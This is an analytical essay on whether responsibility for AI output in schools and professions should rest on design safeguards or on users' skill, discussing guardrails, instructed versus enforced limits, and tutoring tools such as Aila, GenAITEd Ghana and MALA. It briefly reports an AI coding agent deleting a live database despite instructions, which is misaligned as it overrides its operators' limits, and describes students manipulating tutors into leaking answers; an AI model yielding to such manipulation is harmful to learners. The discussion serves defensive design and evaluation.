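# Design safeguards or user skill: where responsibility for AI output can be placed

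## What it means to build responsibility into an AI tool

Teachers, doctors, lawyers and civil servants use AI tools to draft lessons, notes, letters and advice. Most of these tools rest on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to requests. It can write a false statement as fluently as a true one, and it can give different replies to the same request. Somebody therefore has to keep bad output from reaching a pupil, patient or client.

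People disagree about who should be responsible for an AI tool's output. Some designers want to build limits into the tool itself, while others rely on users to write good requests and check the results. A third group places responsibility on the school, hospital or company that deployed the tool. In education, *GenAITEd Ghana* (Nyaaba, Kyeremeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher-training system in which responsibility is "structurally embedded" and does not depend on each user's skill. That phrase can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others.

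### Control and answerability

People use "responsibility" for an AI tool's output in two senses, control and answerability, and often switch between them. Control is the power to determine what the tool produces, and so to prevent bad results. Answerability is a person's or organization's obligation to explain a failure, put it right and bear the consequences.

A design can provide control. For example, a lift that will not move while its doors are open prevents one kind of accident, however careless the passengers are. But if the lift fails anyway, its owner or maker still has to explain why.

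Whether an AI system could ever be answerable is disputed. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, offers a usable test: an agent is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a school board, if the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. Kun thinks too much of today's AI fails on all three counts. A chatbot will reply when asked why it made a mistake, but nothing guarantees that the reply gives the actual cause. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that AI systems have no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions.

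*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that it would be useful to be able to hold an AI system itself accountable, or an entity tied to it, at least when the system is autonomous and can do serious harm. Its owner may die while it keeps running, or may hide behind shell companies. The argument rests mostly on cases where the owner is missing. A lesson planner has a known builder and is used by a known school, so there is little reason to hold the software itself accountable.

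Answerability is also different from blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats answerability as being open to a demand for one's reasons, and blame as appropriate only if the answer fails. A head teacher may owe parents an explanation for a faulty worksheet but deserve no blame if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the fault. An organisation can also assign answerability badly. *No One to Blame* describes "nominal responsibility", where a named person is answerable on paper but has no authority to intervene.

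### One request, step by step

Oak National Academy, a public body that supplies free teaching materials in England, runs a lesson-planning tool called Aila. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's safeguards, and Oak's transparency record from December 2024, *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, explains how it works. Suppose a student teacher asks Aila for a lesson on adding fractions.

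The request starts as a user prompt, which is whatever the person types or says to the tool. The student teacher has control here, because the tool has to guess at anything the request leaves vague. Aila uses a model to sort the lesson title into a subject and a key stage (a band of school years), and a wrong guess would pitch the whole lesson at the wrong age. A filter also screens the message for attempts to manipulate the tool, and an honest request about fractions should pass it.

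Aila's software then adds a system prompt, the instructions that the builder gives the model for every conversation. Oak's prompt covers good teaching practice, what suits each age, the format of a lesson plan, and a check for Americanisms. Oak's staff could prevent an error at this stage by writing better instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes an order of authority in such systems, with the model developer's rules first, the deploying organisation's second, and the user's last. Users usually cannot see the instructions that outrank theirs, though Oak publishes its prompt.

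The system prompt can include an existing lesson found by retrieval. Aila searches Oak's own lessons for close matches, a second model ranks them, and the student teacher may pick one as a basis or pick none. At this stage, both the student teacher and the subject experts who wrote the lessons have some control.

Next the model writes the plan. In the 2024 record, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI could have prevented an error through training, and Oak could have chosen another model, but both made their decisions long before anyone asked for this lesson.

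A separate model then moderates each section as it appears. It is not given the request or Aila's instructions, so that neither can influence its scores. It rates the text on a five-point scale, where 5 means no concern. A lower score for sensitive content brings up a warning, and a lower score in any "toxic" category blocks the lesson and ends the session. These categories cover matters such as violence, self-harm and discriminatory language, but not arithmetic, so a worksheet that gives 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a common beginner's mistake, gives no grounds for a lower score. Oak uses other models to judge the quality of lessons, but it does this to improve the tool over time.

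The remaining safeguard is human review. Oak designed Aila so that its output always goes through a teacher before reaching pupils, and it expects teachers to check the content before and after they download it. The student teacher can correct the sum if they notice the error. In *Choosing AI for your school?*, written for Oak, Urquhart (2026) acknowledges that non-specialists and early-career teachers might not notice errors.

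So several parties had some control over the lesson, but by the end nearly all the remaining control over this particular mistake lay with the student teacher, the least experienced of them. Accountability is assigned differently. Oak's record names its Director of Product and Engineering as the senior responsible owner. Urquhart writes that accountability "sits with us", while professional judgement sits firmly with the teacher. Those statements fit together well enough for a harmful lesson that Aila should have blocked, but for the wrong sum they leave it unclear whether Oak or the student teacher owes the parents an explanation.

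### Guardrails, retrieval grounding and role separation

A guardrail is a check on what goes into or comes out of a model that can block, change or flag it. Some builders call a set of guardrails around a model a guardrail firewall. Aila uses one guardrail to filter incoming messages and another to moderate outgoing text. The simplest guardrails are lists of forbidden words, which ordinary software applies the same way every time. No word list captures hate speech, so builders also train models to recognise it, but the results can vary. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their moderating model is not always consistent, and deliberately made it oversensitive.

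Retrieval grounding, technically called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means fetching passages from a document collection and giving them to the model to base its answer on. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a typical example, the programming tutor in *EduGuard*. Their software cuts course materials into segments of 180 to 250 words, searches them by both meaning and exact wording (which matters for error messages), and gives the model the five best matches. Retrieval is curriculum-restricted when the collection holds only approved curriculum or course material. This limits what the model receives, but the model still writes the answer, and it can misread a passage, add to it, or give away a complete solution when the student should have had a hint.

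Role separation divides permissions among users, or tasks among models, so that each can do only its own part. Oak, for instance, gives full access to Aila's database only to engineers working on the tool. The usual way to divide tasks among models is to add a checker, a separate model or program that judges another model's output. EduGuard uses one model to write answers and a different kind of model to test whether the course material supports each claim, because a model reviewing its own work may repeat its mistakes. Hossain and colleagues call their checker separate but not fully independent, since both models learned from web text and may share its biases.

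### Instructed and enforced limits

An instructed limit is a restriction given to the model as text, which the model may fail to follow. An enforced limit, such as an access permission, is applied by ordinary software outside the model, and the model cannot override it.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, discusses a case in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Those instructions were an instructed limit. An enforced limit would have been a database account with no permission to delete. The agent could still have issued the command, but the database would have rejected it. Baracaldo calls the use of instructed limits "Pretty Please" enforcement. It is popular because anyone can easily write any rule into a prompt, including rules that no software could check.

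Instructed limits also fail in ordinary tutoring. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), researchers told models to write hints for mathematics problems without revealing the final answer. The answer still appeared word for word in as many as 8% of a small model's hints and 2% of a larger one's. Current models may well leak answers less often, but a lower rate would still leave some failures. Teachers seem to suspect that such instructions are unreliable. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), 19.6% of the instructions that schoolteachers wrote for a classroom chatbot told it not to give direct answers, even though the teachers knew that the system prompt already discouraged this.

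*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source programs hand a decision or a piece of work to a language model. It sorted the limits around each one into three grades: the program only asks the model to comply, the program checks the result, or the model has no means of breaking the rule. The last two count as enforced. Of the limits written into prompts, 67% were only requests, including 268 that simple code could have checked. The sample covered agents, which are programs that use tools and take actions, and excluded plain chatbots, so the percentages do not carry over to tutoring tools.

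The same work shows that enforcement can be weak. STORM, a research-writing program in the sample, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." Its code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case. Across the sample, 63% of the limits the researchers judged necessary were missing or incomplete, although most programs had some checks. The researchers could trigger a harmful result in 38 cases, and a small code fix stopped it in every case.

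Many safeguards mix the two kinds. When Aila blocks a toxic lesson, the block is enforced, because the teacher loses access whatever the main model wrote. But another model judges whether the lesson is toxic, and it may be wrong. Some rules allow only soft enforcement. Baracaldo accepts this for vague standards, such as not flattering the user, and "suitable for eleven-year-olds" looks like the same sort of rule.

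The word "structural" therefore needs explaining when it is applied to a safeguard, because it can describe either a sentence in a system prompt or a permission in a database. For an instructed limit, the useful evidence is a measured failure rate under realistic use. For an enforced limit, it is more useful to know exactly what the software checks, since a permission that reliably protects the database does not check the fractions worksheet.

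### Errors and misuse

One kind of bad output is an error, meaning false, unsuitable or off-curriculum output from honest use, such as a wrong sum. Even accurate output is an error if it is unsuitable for the students. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) gives the example of a learning system trained only on data from high-achieving students, which teachers should not use in low-achieving classes. The teacher who chooses the tool is best placed to prevent that error.

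Misuse means getting the tool to do what its rules forbid. In most software, the attacker is an outsider. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, points out that the attacker in a tutoring tool is often the student, who wants the full solution before a deadline and tries to prompt the tutor into breaking its rules.

The same output can be an error or the result of misuse. An AI tutor that gives a pupil the answer when asked for a hint has made an error, while a pupil who tricks the tutor into giving that answer has misused it. A safeguard may work against one and be useless against the other. A filter for manipulative messages will not catch a wrong sum, for example, and a determined student can still trick a tutor that has a library of excellent lessons.

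### Four rates

Researchers measure these failures with four rates, each a simple fraction.

The bypass rate is the share of forbidden requests that get past a guardrail. In Maiorano's test, 171 of 369 forbidden requests got through, a bypass rate of 46.34%.

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a guardrail wrongly blocks. Maiorano's guardrails blocked none of 111 legitimate questions, a rate of 0%. Clark and colleagues give the example of Aila, which may block a lesson titled "weapons of mass destruction" on its title alone, even though the finished lesson could have been an appropriate one for Year 11 pupils on religious views of such weapons.

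The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are unsupported or false but stated as fact. EduGuard's was 4.9%. Some studies count answers instead of claims, which can change the figure a great deal. If ten answers contain ten claims each, and five of the answers contain one false claim, the rate is 5% by claims and 50% by answers. Even a published formula may not make clear what a study counted. Hossain and colleagues define grounding as the supported share of claims and hallucination as the unsupported share, so the two should add up to 100%, but they report 89.4% and 4.9%. Presumably they did not count some unsupported claims as hallucinations because the tutor had not presented them as fact.

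Answer leakage occurs when a tutoring tool gives a full solution where its rules allow only hints. The leakage rate is the number of these violations divided by the number of requests under a hints-only rule, so EduGuard's 9.8% means roughly 10 violations per 100 such requests. Studies also differ in what they count as leakage. The study of mathematics hints counted only a final answer that appeared word for word, while *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) judges every tutor turn in a conversation and also counts the disclosure of key steps. A tutor that works through everything except the final answer would score perfectly on the first measure but poorly on the second.

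## The case for building responsibility into the design

The wrong sum in the fractions worksheet got through because the last safeguard was a student teacher who might not notice it. People who favour design safeguards think the builder should change the tool so that less depends on users' care, rather than starting by training student teachers to check more carefully. They argue that any safeguard that needs every user to be careful every time will eventually fail. The argument is older than AI, and its best support comes from hospitals, factories and the software industry.

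### Human error in safety science

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, described two approaches to mistakes. People who take the person approach blame mistakes on individuals being forgetful, careless or poorly motivated, and respond with warning posters, extra procedures, discipline and retraining. People who take the system approach expect mistakes even in the best organisations, and ask what made a mistake likely and why no safeguard caught it.

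Reason, a psychologist writing for doctors, preferred the system approach, mainly because similar circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is involved. Retraining one nurse leaves those circumstances in place for the next. Blame also discourages people from reporting mistakes, and an organisation that does not hear about mistakes cannot find their causes. Reason cites a finding that some 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. The person approach survives partly because it suits managers, who want to separate a worker's mistake from the institution's responsibility. A college that responds to a faulty worksheet by sending the student teacher on a course may also be separating the mistake from its own responsibility.

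In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and harm occurs when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, the mistakes of people in direct contact with the patient. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which designers, builders and managers create, sometimes years earlier. In the fractions case, the active failure is that the student teacher did not notice the sum, and the latent condition is a moderation step that does not cover arithmetic. Latent conditions are the better target because an organisation can find and fix them before anything goes wrong.

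Extra checks help only if they catch faults that the others miss. Suppose three checks each miss one faulty worksheet in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one faulty worksheet in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same worksheets, one in ten still gets through. A language model and its checker may miss the same faults, as in EduGuard.

Brain research also gives the system approach some support. *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review of how people detect their own errors, concludes that errors are a normal part of human information processing, so designers should build systems that tolerate them. The evidence is about how people process sensations and movements, which is quite different from judging a lesson plan.

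But Reason did not want to remove people from the system. Air traffic control centres, nuclear power plants and US Navy aircraft carriers have few accidents for such dangerous work, and Reason credited this partly to staff who notice changes and adjust in time. These organisations train their staff to recognise errors and recover from them. Reason criticised managers who put most of their effort into making individuals less fallible and leave the surrounding conditions unchanged. The system approach therefore supports design safeguards, but it gives no reason to stop training users.

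### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures by how well they generally work. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has five levels:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink.
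3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from workers.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, and include training, job rotation and rest breaks.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, protects workers only if they use it correctly and consistently.

The first three levels rank higher because they need little human action to work.

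The ranking was meant for physical hazards, but it applies fairly well to AI output. For the fractions worksheet, elimination would mean giving the student teacher a worksheet that a mathematics teacher had written and checked. Substitution would mean using a calculator program instead of a language model for the sums. An engineering control would be software that recalculates every answer and blocks the worksheet if one is wrong. Training student teachers to check AI output is an administrative control. The check itself is closest to wearing a respirator, since it works only if the person does it properly every time.

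Limits written as instructions are harder to place in the hierarchy. A line in the system prompt that tells the model to check its arithmetic resembles an engineering control, because it is part of the tool and requires nothing of the user. But according to CDC, the most effective engineering controls prevent users from interfering with them, and a student may be able to talk a model out of an instruction. The model may also ignore the line on its own. In practice, the line is more like a safety notice on a factory wall, read by a model instead of a worker. This is a problem for the design view, because the hierarchy gives no reason to trust a notice to a model more than a trained teacher.

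The upper levels of the hierarchy also require someone to specify the hazard. Instruments can measure solvent in a factory's air, and software can recalculate a sum, but no simple program can determine whether an explanation will confuse eleven-year-olds. For that kind of error, the only dependable upper-level option may be not to use the tool.

### Secure by design

Software companies have often left security to their customers, who had to install fixes, change unsafe settings and watch for attacks. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and partners from six more countries, urged makers to take over much of this work. Its first principle is that the burden of security should not fall solely on the customer. A product is "secure by design" if its makers treated customers' security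 as a core goal from the start, and "secure by default" if it is safe to use straight away at no extra charge, just as new cars come with seatbelts. (A seatbelt still needs somebody to fasten it, so the comparison concedes something to the other side.)

CISA's most persuasive point is that a few root causes produce a large share of security flaws, so one design change can remove a whole class of them. In an SQL injection attack, for example, someone types database commands into a box meant for a name, and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from the commands. Customers need no training and probably won't know the protection exists.

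Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, because the system prompt and the user prompt both reach the model as text. Builders can still use parameterised queries to protect a database, but they do not yet have a comparable safeguard for an AI tutor's instruction not to reveal the answer.

In October 2023, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including CISA, extended the principles to AI systems. They argued that responsibility belongs with manufacturers because it is most likely to prevent harm there. A month later, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) published joint guidelines for AI providers, arguing that users typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of the systems they use. Providers should therefore take responsibility for users' security, and ideally make the safest setting the only one. If a provider cannot remove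 a risk, it should tell users about it and advise them on safe use, which leaves users with part of the responsibility.

Governments disagree about whether to make this a legal duty. The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires products to be secure by design, according to a guide of the same name from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Companies have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited flaws since September 11, 2026, and the full product rules apply from December 2027. The United States has moved the other way. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Trump administration's cyber strategy departs from the 2023 strategy, which sought to shift liability towards the developers of insecure software. The European law and both American strategies deal with security, not with errors such as a wrong sum.

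### Applying the argument to AI tools

The argument for building responsibility into AI tools is that users differ in knowledge, get tired and often work in a hurry, whereas a builder's decision affects everyone who uses the tool, including the least experienced teacher at the end of a long term. Users also usually cannot see the system prompt or the filters, so they cannot tell which safeguards have worked.

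Suppose teachers use a tool to make 10,000 worksheets, 5% of which contain an error, and teachers catch 80% of the faulty ones. Of the 500 faulty worksheets, 100 reach pupils. The builder could halve that number by halving the tool's error rate. Trainers could also halve it by raising the share that teachers catch from 80% to 90%, but they would have to reach every teacher and start again with each new intake, while the builder makes one change. The CDC makes a similar point about engineering controls, which can cost more at first but tend to cost less to run, especially when they protect many people.

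The example assumes that teachers still catch 80% of the errors when errors become rarer, but they may become less careful. Scale can also be a disadvantage, because a bad design decision reaches every user.

The claim that users cannot see inside the tool holds for a security flaw or a badly written system prompt. It is weaker for a wrong sum, which is visible on the page and which a mathematics teacher can spot more easily than the company that built the tool. So the case for design is strongest where the failure is hidden from users or where the users are beginners, as student teachers are.

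Schools already limit access to other powerful tools. In a January 2026 blog post, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that researches education policy, points out that young children get blunt scissors and that chemistry laboratories stay locked until students have been trained. It wants strong filters on AI for the youngest pupils and looser rules as they grow older. As with the laboratory, training is also part of the plan, and pupils would learn to question AI and to think before they prompt.

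### GenAITEd Ghana

Nyaaba and colleagues built their prototype for Ghana's Colleges of Education. Responsibility is meant to be "structurally embedded" in it. Lecturers create AI agents for their courses, and student teachers join them with a passkey.

Nyaaba and colleagues built the system on Ghana's national school curriculum, converting official syllabuses into records with six fields: subject, grade level, strand, sub-strand, core competency and learning indicator (a statement of what a pupil should be able to do). When a student teacher asks a question, software identifies what the request is for and retrieves the matching part of the curriculum. It adds this to a prompt template along with Ghanaian names, proverbs and classroom terms, then sends the prompt to a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

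This helps beginners, who do not have to know which curriculum details to mention. But the six fields describe what pupils should learn, not the answers. A record might list adding fractions with different denominators as a lesson topic, but not that 1/2 + 1/3 is 5/6. The software can also retrieve sample activities and assessment templates, which might help more.

The prototype has two layers of prompts. The first is a set of system prompts that define each agent's role, the curriculum boundaries, the ethical constraints and the retrieval rules. The second shapes the conversation. The agent asks the student teacher questions, summarises what they seem to want, and waits for them to confirm or correct the summary before it answers. This deals with vague requests without teaching anyone to write better ones, and is probably the system's best example of design replacing user skill. Nyaaba and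 colleagues say it also minimises hallucinations, but they did not measure this.

Every user is a teacher, a student teacher or an administrator. The server checks each user's login token to control what they can open. Teachers can read the transcripts of student groups, join the groups and correct misunderstandings. The table groups these parts by what enforces each limit.

| Part of the system | What applies the limit | Kind of limit |
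|---|---|---|
| Three user roles | Login tokens and permission checks on the server | Enforced |
| Passkeys for groups | A check on the server | Enforced |
| Retrieval before generation | Software adds curriculum records to the prompt, and the model decides how to use them | Enforced retrieval, instructed use |
| Curriculum and ethical boundaries | System prompts | Largely instructed |
| Questions, summary and confirmation | Conversational prompts | Apparently instructed |
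| Use of material from the web | A file of prompt instructions | Apparently instructed |
| Teacher access to chat histories | Permissions decide who can read them, and teachers must spot any problem | Enforced access, but no limit on output |
| "Guardrail firewalls" | Not specified | Unclear |

The enforced limits mostly protect accounts and data, while the limits on what an agent may tell a student teacher seem to be set largely by prompt text. Nyaaba and colleagues conclude that they turned ethical principles into "enforceable design features", which fairly describes the login system but not the ethical boundaries.

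The guardrail firewalls could change this assessment. Nyaaba and colleagues write that the firewalls enforce ethical constraints, adherence to the curriculum and the boundaries between roles, but do not describe a word list, a trained filter or any rule for blocking a reply. The firewalls may be separate software that checks each message, or just another name for the system prompts.

Unlike the other safeguards, access to chat histories lets a teacher discover a bad answer only after a student teacher has read it. The system also records the curriculum entry and model it used, which should help trace the cause. However, the tested version stored conversations by session, and teachers could not yet reliably look back over several days.

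### What the evaluation measured

Nyaaba and colleagues evaluated the prototype in three ways. In the first, simulated use, testers logged in as teachers and student teachers, set up agents and groups, and held conversations by text and voice. The main features worked, and responses took about 1.8 seconds on average, but cloning teachers' voices was unreliable. The paper reports that the system "consistently" matched requests to the right part of the curriculum, but does not give the number of requests or the success rate.

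They also mapped the design onto policy frameworks from the OECD, UNESCO and the African Union. For accountability, the frameworks call for clear ownership and a way to audit the system, and the matching features were control by the institution, audit logs and local oversight. The mapping shows that the design includes something relevant to each principle, but not that any of it works, since an audit log would count even if nobody read it.

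Finally, five teacher educators, among them a former dean and a head of department, gave written feedback. The paper is inconsistent about whether they interacted with the system, as described in the account of the procedure, or reviewed a recorded demonstration and filled in a questionnaire, as described in the account of the analysis. The difference is important because someone watching a recording cannot test how the system responds to an awkward question. All five thought the system fitted Ghana's curriculum well.

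None of this produced an error rate, a bypass rate or any other measure of bad output. Nyaaba and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the system's readiness, not classroom use or learning. They showed that a small team could build such a system and that five experienced educators liked it, which is useful for a prototype but does not show that responsibility no longer depends on user skill. Researchers could test that by giving skilled and unskilled prompt writers the same tasks on both GenAITEd Ghana and an ordinary chatbot. If the design replaces skill, the gap between the two groups should be much smaller with GenAITEd Ghana.

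### The skill of configuring an agent

The five experts also had doubts. One warned that a lecturer who knew little about customisation might create "a poorly configured AI that provides incorrect responses to users". Another thought the system's effectiveness could depend on the quality of the teacher's input and professional judgement. A lecturer who creates an agent chooses its subject, level, tone and ethical boundaries, and could get any of these wrong.

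The design therefore moves much of the need for skill from the student teacher who asks the questions to the lecturer who configures the agent. That could well be an improvement, since there are fewer lecturers than students, they know more about teaching, and each can set up an agent once for a whole course. But a mistake in the configuration also affects the whole course. In Reason's terms it is a latent condition, and student teachers are badly placed to find it because they are still learning the subject. Nyaaba and colleagues accept that lecturers will need continuing professional development in customising and overseeing their agents, so their design safeguard still depends on training users, in this case the lecturers.

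### A tutor built from modules

Gabelmann, Jahn and colleagues (2026), in *Modularizing Educational LLM-Agency for Fostering Responsible Learning Assistance*, make a different argument for building responsibility into the design. They object to tutors that run on one long system prompt. A tutor should explain concepts freely but hold back the solutions to exercises, and a model with instructions for both may do one when it should do the other. It is then hard to tell which instruction failed, and rewriting the prompt to improve the hints may make the explanations worse.

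They list six requirements for a responsible tutor:

- Educators can control each kind of help separately.
- Students do the thinking themselves.
- People can find out why the tutor gave a hint instead of an explanation.
- Educators can oversee the tutor and intervene.
- The tutor has explicit priorities for cases where a student's wish for a quick answer conflicts with learning.
- Builders prepare for misuse and mistakes, and can correct them.

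Gabelmann and colleagues chose requirements that constrain both how a system is built and how it behaves. In their tutor, MALA, a language model classifies each student message, and software then passes the message to one of four modules, each with its own system prompt. The hint module assesses the student's progress without showing the assessment, then offers the smallest useful hint. The explanation module gives short definitions. The feedback module has a sample solution and judges whether the student's attempt is correct, partly correct or incorrect before writing a reply. A fallback module handles everything else, including attempts to get around the rules. A student who demands the full solution should reach the hint module, whose prompt instructs the model to refuse.

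MALA's software sends each request to a module, but one model chooses the module and another has to follow its prompt. Gabelmann and colleagues note that this could fail if a student presents an exercise as a request for a "worked example" and gets the solution from the explanation module. MALA's limits are therefore better organised, but they still depend on models following instructions.

Dividing the system into modules still makes faults easier to find. If the log shows that a request for a hint went to the explanation module, the fault is in the classifier. If the hint module received the request but gave too much away, an educator can rewrite that module's prompt without changing the others. Knowing where the fault is also helps whoever has to explain the failure. MALA can log the model's private reasoning too, but that is weaker evidence than the record of which module handled the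 request, because it may not give the actual cause.

Gabelmann and colleagues tried MALA, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in the last three weeks of a statistics course for computer science undergraduates. They recorded 62 usernames and 128 conversations, of which 97 went beyond a single exchange. GPT-5 analysed the conversations, classing 95 as genuine attempts to learn and 63% as at least partly resolved. In a separate test, a researcher repeatedly demanded a solution, even claiming that they would otherwise fail the course, but the hint module never gave one.

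The trial shows that students will use such a tutor and that it can resist at least one persistent person. It had no control group, no leakage rate and no single-prompt version of the tutor, so it cannot show that modules work better than a single prompt. A fairly easy way to compare them would be to send the same student messages to both versions and count the solutions each gives away. The design also includes a course map, still only a proposal, that would record which ideas depend on others, so that the tutor could send a student struggling with expected value back to random variables.

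Gabelmann and colleagues also doubt that design can be enough. They expect students to keep using general chatbots for convenience, and call it "equally necessary" to teach students to evaluate AI output critically. A builder's design decision affects everyone who uses the tool, but it doesn't help a student who opens ChatGPT in another window.

### Control over the model

GenAITEd Ghana and MALA both send requests to language models run by outside companies. A college can change its prompts and permissions, but not the model itself. *Responsible Human-AI Collaboration as an Architectural Problem* (Tuguldur and Sonpatki, 2026) treats this as a basic problem for public education, where institutions remain accountable for AI behaviour they do not govern.

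Tuguldur and Sonpatki propose "architectural governability" as a standard, meaning the extent to which an institution can direct, audit and adapt the behaviour of its AI. They name four conditions that affect it: locality (where the system runs), modularity, governance autonomy and socio-technical fit (roughly, how well the system suits the people and the institution). They contrast large models in the cloud with groups of small models that an institution runs itself, and argue that the choice of architecture largely determines whether anyone can govern the resulting system.

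The argument is conceptual, but it reveals a weakness in GenAITEd Ghana. The prototype can send a request to a different company's model depending on cost, speed and text length. Models differ in how well they follow instructions, so an ethical boundary that held in one conversation could fail in the next, even if nobody at the college had changed its wording. The login permissions would still work, because they do not depend on the model.

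Running a small model locally would give the college more control, and Gabelmann and colleagues also want local systems, to protect students' data and institutions' independence. But small models may follow instructions less reliably. In the study of mathematics hints, for example, the small model leaked more answers than the larger one. A college that switched could inspect and repair its tutor, but the tutor might break its rules more often. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much less reliable current small models are than larger ones, and on whether anyone at the college has the time and skill to make repairs.

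## The case for trained users and professional judgement

People who favour training argue that the builder of an AI tool cannot supply knowledge of the particular class, patient or client. They see the user as the person best able to tell whether a reply suits the case, rather than mainly as a source of mistakes. They also argue that skill carries over from one tool to the next, that people who sign their work must be able to judge it, and that learning to question AI is part of a good education. All of these arguments are stronger for experienced users than for beginners like the student teacher with the fractions worksheet.

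### Knowledge of the particular case

A doctor may know that a patient lives alone and will struggle with a complicated set of tablets. A lawyer may know that a client wants to stay on good terms with the other side. An AI tool has these facts only if somebody types them in, and it takes someone who knows the work to realise that they matter.

In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (November 2026), Aniefuna reported a small example from teaching. During research into how teachers use AI to match lessons to pupils' interests, a chatbot suggested the video game Minecraft for a lesson on circles, radius and diameter. The main idea of the lesson is that all points on a circle are the same distance from its centre. Minecraft is popular with pupils, but its world is made of blocks, so a shape that looks round from a distance has a stepped edge and lacks this property.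 Aniefuna does not say who noticed the problem, but noticing it takes some knowledge of both geometry and the game.

Most design safeguards would have let this suggestion through because it contains nothing toxic and names the right curriculum topic. A builder could write a rule about games without circles, but probably only after someone had reported the mistake.

*Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how often teachers use this kind of knowledge. Seven American mathematics teachers used ChatGPT to rewrite problems from their seventh-grade course around things their pupils liked. They produced 143 problems and, after their opening requests, sent another 415 prompts to improve the results. Of these, 92 dealt with unrealistic numbers or quantities, such as half a coin, and 64 with unrealistic situations. When one problem had characters buying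 curtain rods, the teacher asked for something seventh-graders would buy, and ChatGPT changed the rods to posters. Teachers also objected to a problem that tracked a person's weight. Education Week (2026) also reports that AI often struggles to write questions that reflect how people really use mathematics.

The teachers' own knowledge had gaps too. For example, they asked ChatGPT which video-game streamers were popular and whether children still liked a snack called Takis. Walkington and colleagues suggest that teachers may check less in such cases because they assume the model knows more than they do. They also warn that having a teacher in the loop does not guarantee that the teacher will check the output, or that the check will work.

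Supporters of design safeguards can reply that judgement is scarcest where people most want the tool. An experienced mathematics teacher can write a decent problem without help, but a history teacher covering the class, or staff at a clinic with no specialist, want the tool because they lack the knowledge. The teachers in the study had taught for 11.9 years on average, had two hours of training beforehand, and explained their choices aloud to researchers as they worked. Even so, each problem took about four minutes, or 40 minutes for a typical set of ten, and the researchers had to drop their plan for four versions of every problem. A new teacher would know less and probably have no more time.

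I think the argument from local knowledge justifies involving someone who has that knowledge, but it gives no reason to rely on whoever happens to be using the tool.

### Skill that carries over between tools

A safeguard protects people only while they use the product that contains it. Gabelmann and colleagues expected their students to keep using general chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026), written for teachers and school leaders, warn that such tools may lack suitable safeguards because their builders did not design them for schools. A student who has learned to question a chatbot's replies can do so with any chatbot.

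*LLMs need limits*, a blog post by an American high-school teacher, describes how safe tools can leave that skill undeveloped. For more than a school year, the teacher gave students custom chatbots that guided them through exercises, such as moral dilemmas at work and the design of a long project. The students got plenty of help, but the teacher realised they were not learning to use an ordinary chatbot, which starts with an empty text box. The teacher compares the guided bots to a Waymo, a driverless taxi that takes passengers to their destination without making them better drivers.

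The teacher then built an open chatbot that kept the school's usual safeguards but gave students no instructions. They typed bare questions into it, as they would into Google. The teacher taught them to say exactly what they needed, explain their situation, upload the assignment and their own work, and refine their request after each reply. The teacher reported that their prompts improved over time.

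The open chatbot helped some students more than others. One, who hoped to become an architect, uploaded a sketch of a house, learned that it needed a vanishing point, and could later explain why. Another wanted to collect supplies for homeless people and was overwhelmed with options, local shelters, national best practices and questions about state law. That student and the teacher eventually phoned a shelter for advice. The teacher sees this kind of overload more often than the first student's kind of success.

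The teacher's solution is to have students set the limits. They decide on the one thing they need, then tell the chatbot to prioritize the material they have uploaded. This is an instructed limit and a rough version of retrieval grounding. The model may not follow it, but the student knows what the limit is and can object when it fails.

This is one person's account, with no comparison group and no test on an unfamiliar chatbot, but it makes a plausible case that practice with a guided tool doesn't teach people to manage without guidance. It doesn't show that schools should do without safeguards, since the teacher kept them in the open chatbot too.

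Some skills also carry over better than others. Describing a situation clearly should help with any chatbot and any subject, but a student who can do that may still be unable to tell whether the advice is right. The advice about the vanishing point was reasonable, but the teacher admits that AI could give much better feedback on the sketch than the teacher could, so neither of them was well placed to catch a subtle mistake.

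### Responsibility for signed work

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Intern*, Oerther, Oerther and Gadhamshetty argue that engineers, scientists and health professionals remain answerable for their work whatever tools they use. A language model holds no professional responsibility, they write, so an engineer who signs and seals a document cannot pass that responsibility to the model. They cite the American Nurses Association's position that nurses remain responsible even when technology fails. Professionals need to be able to judge the output if they must answer for it.

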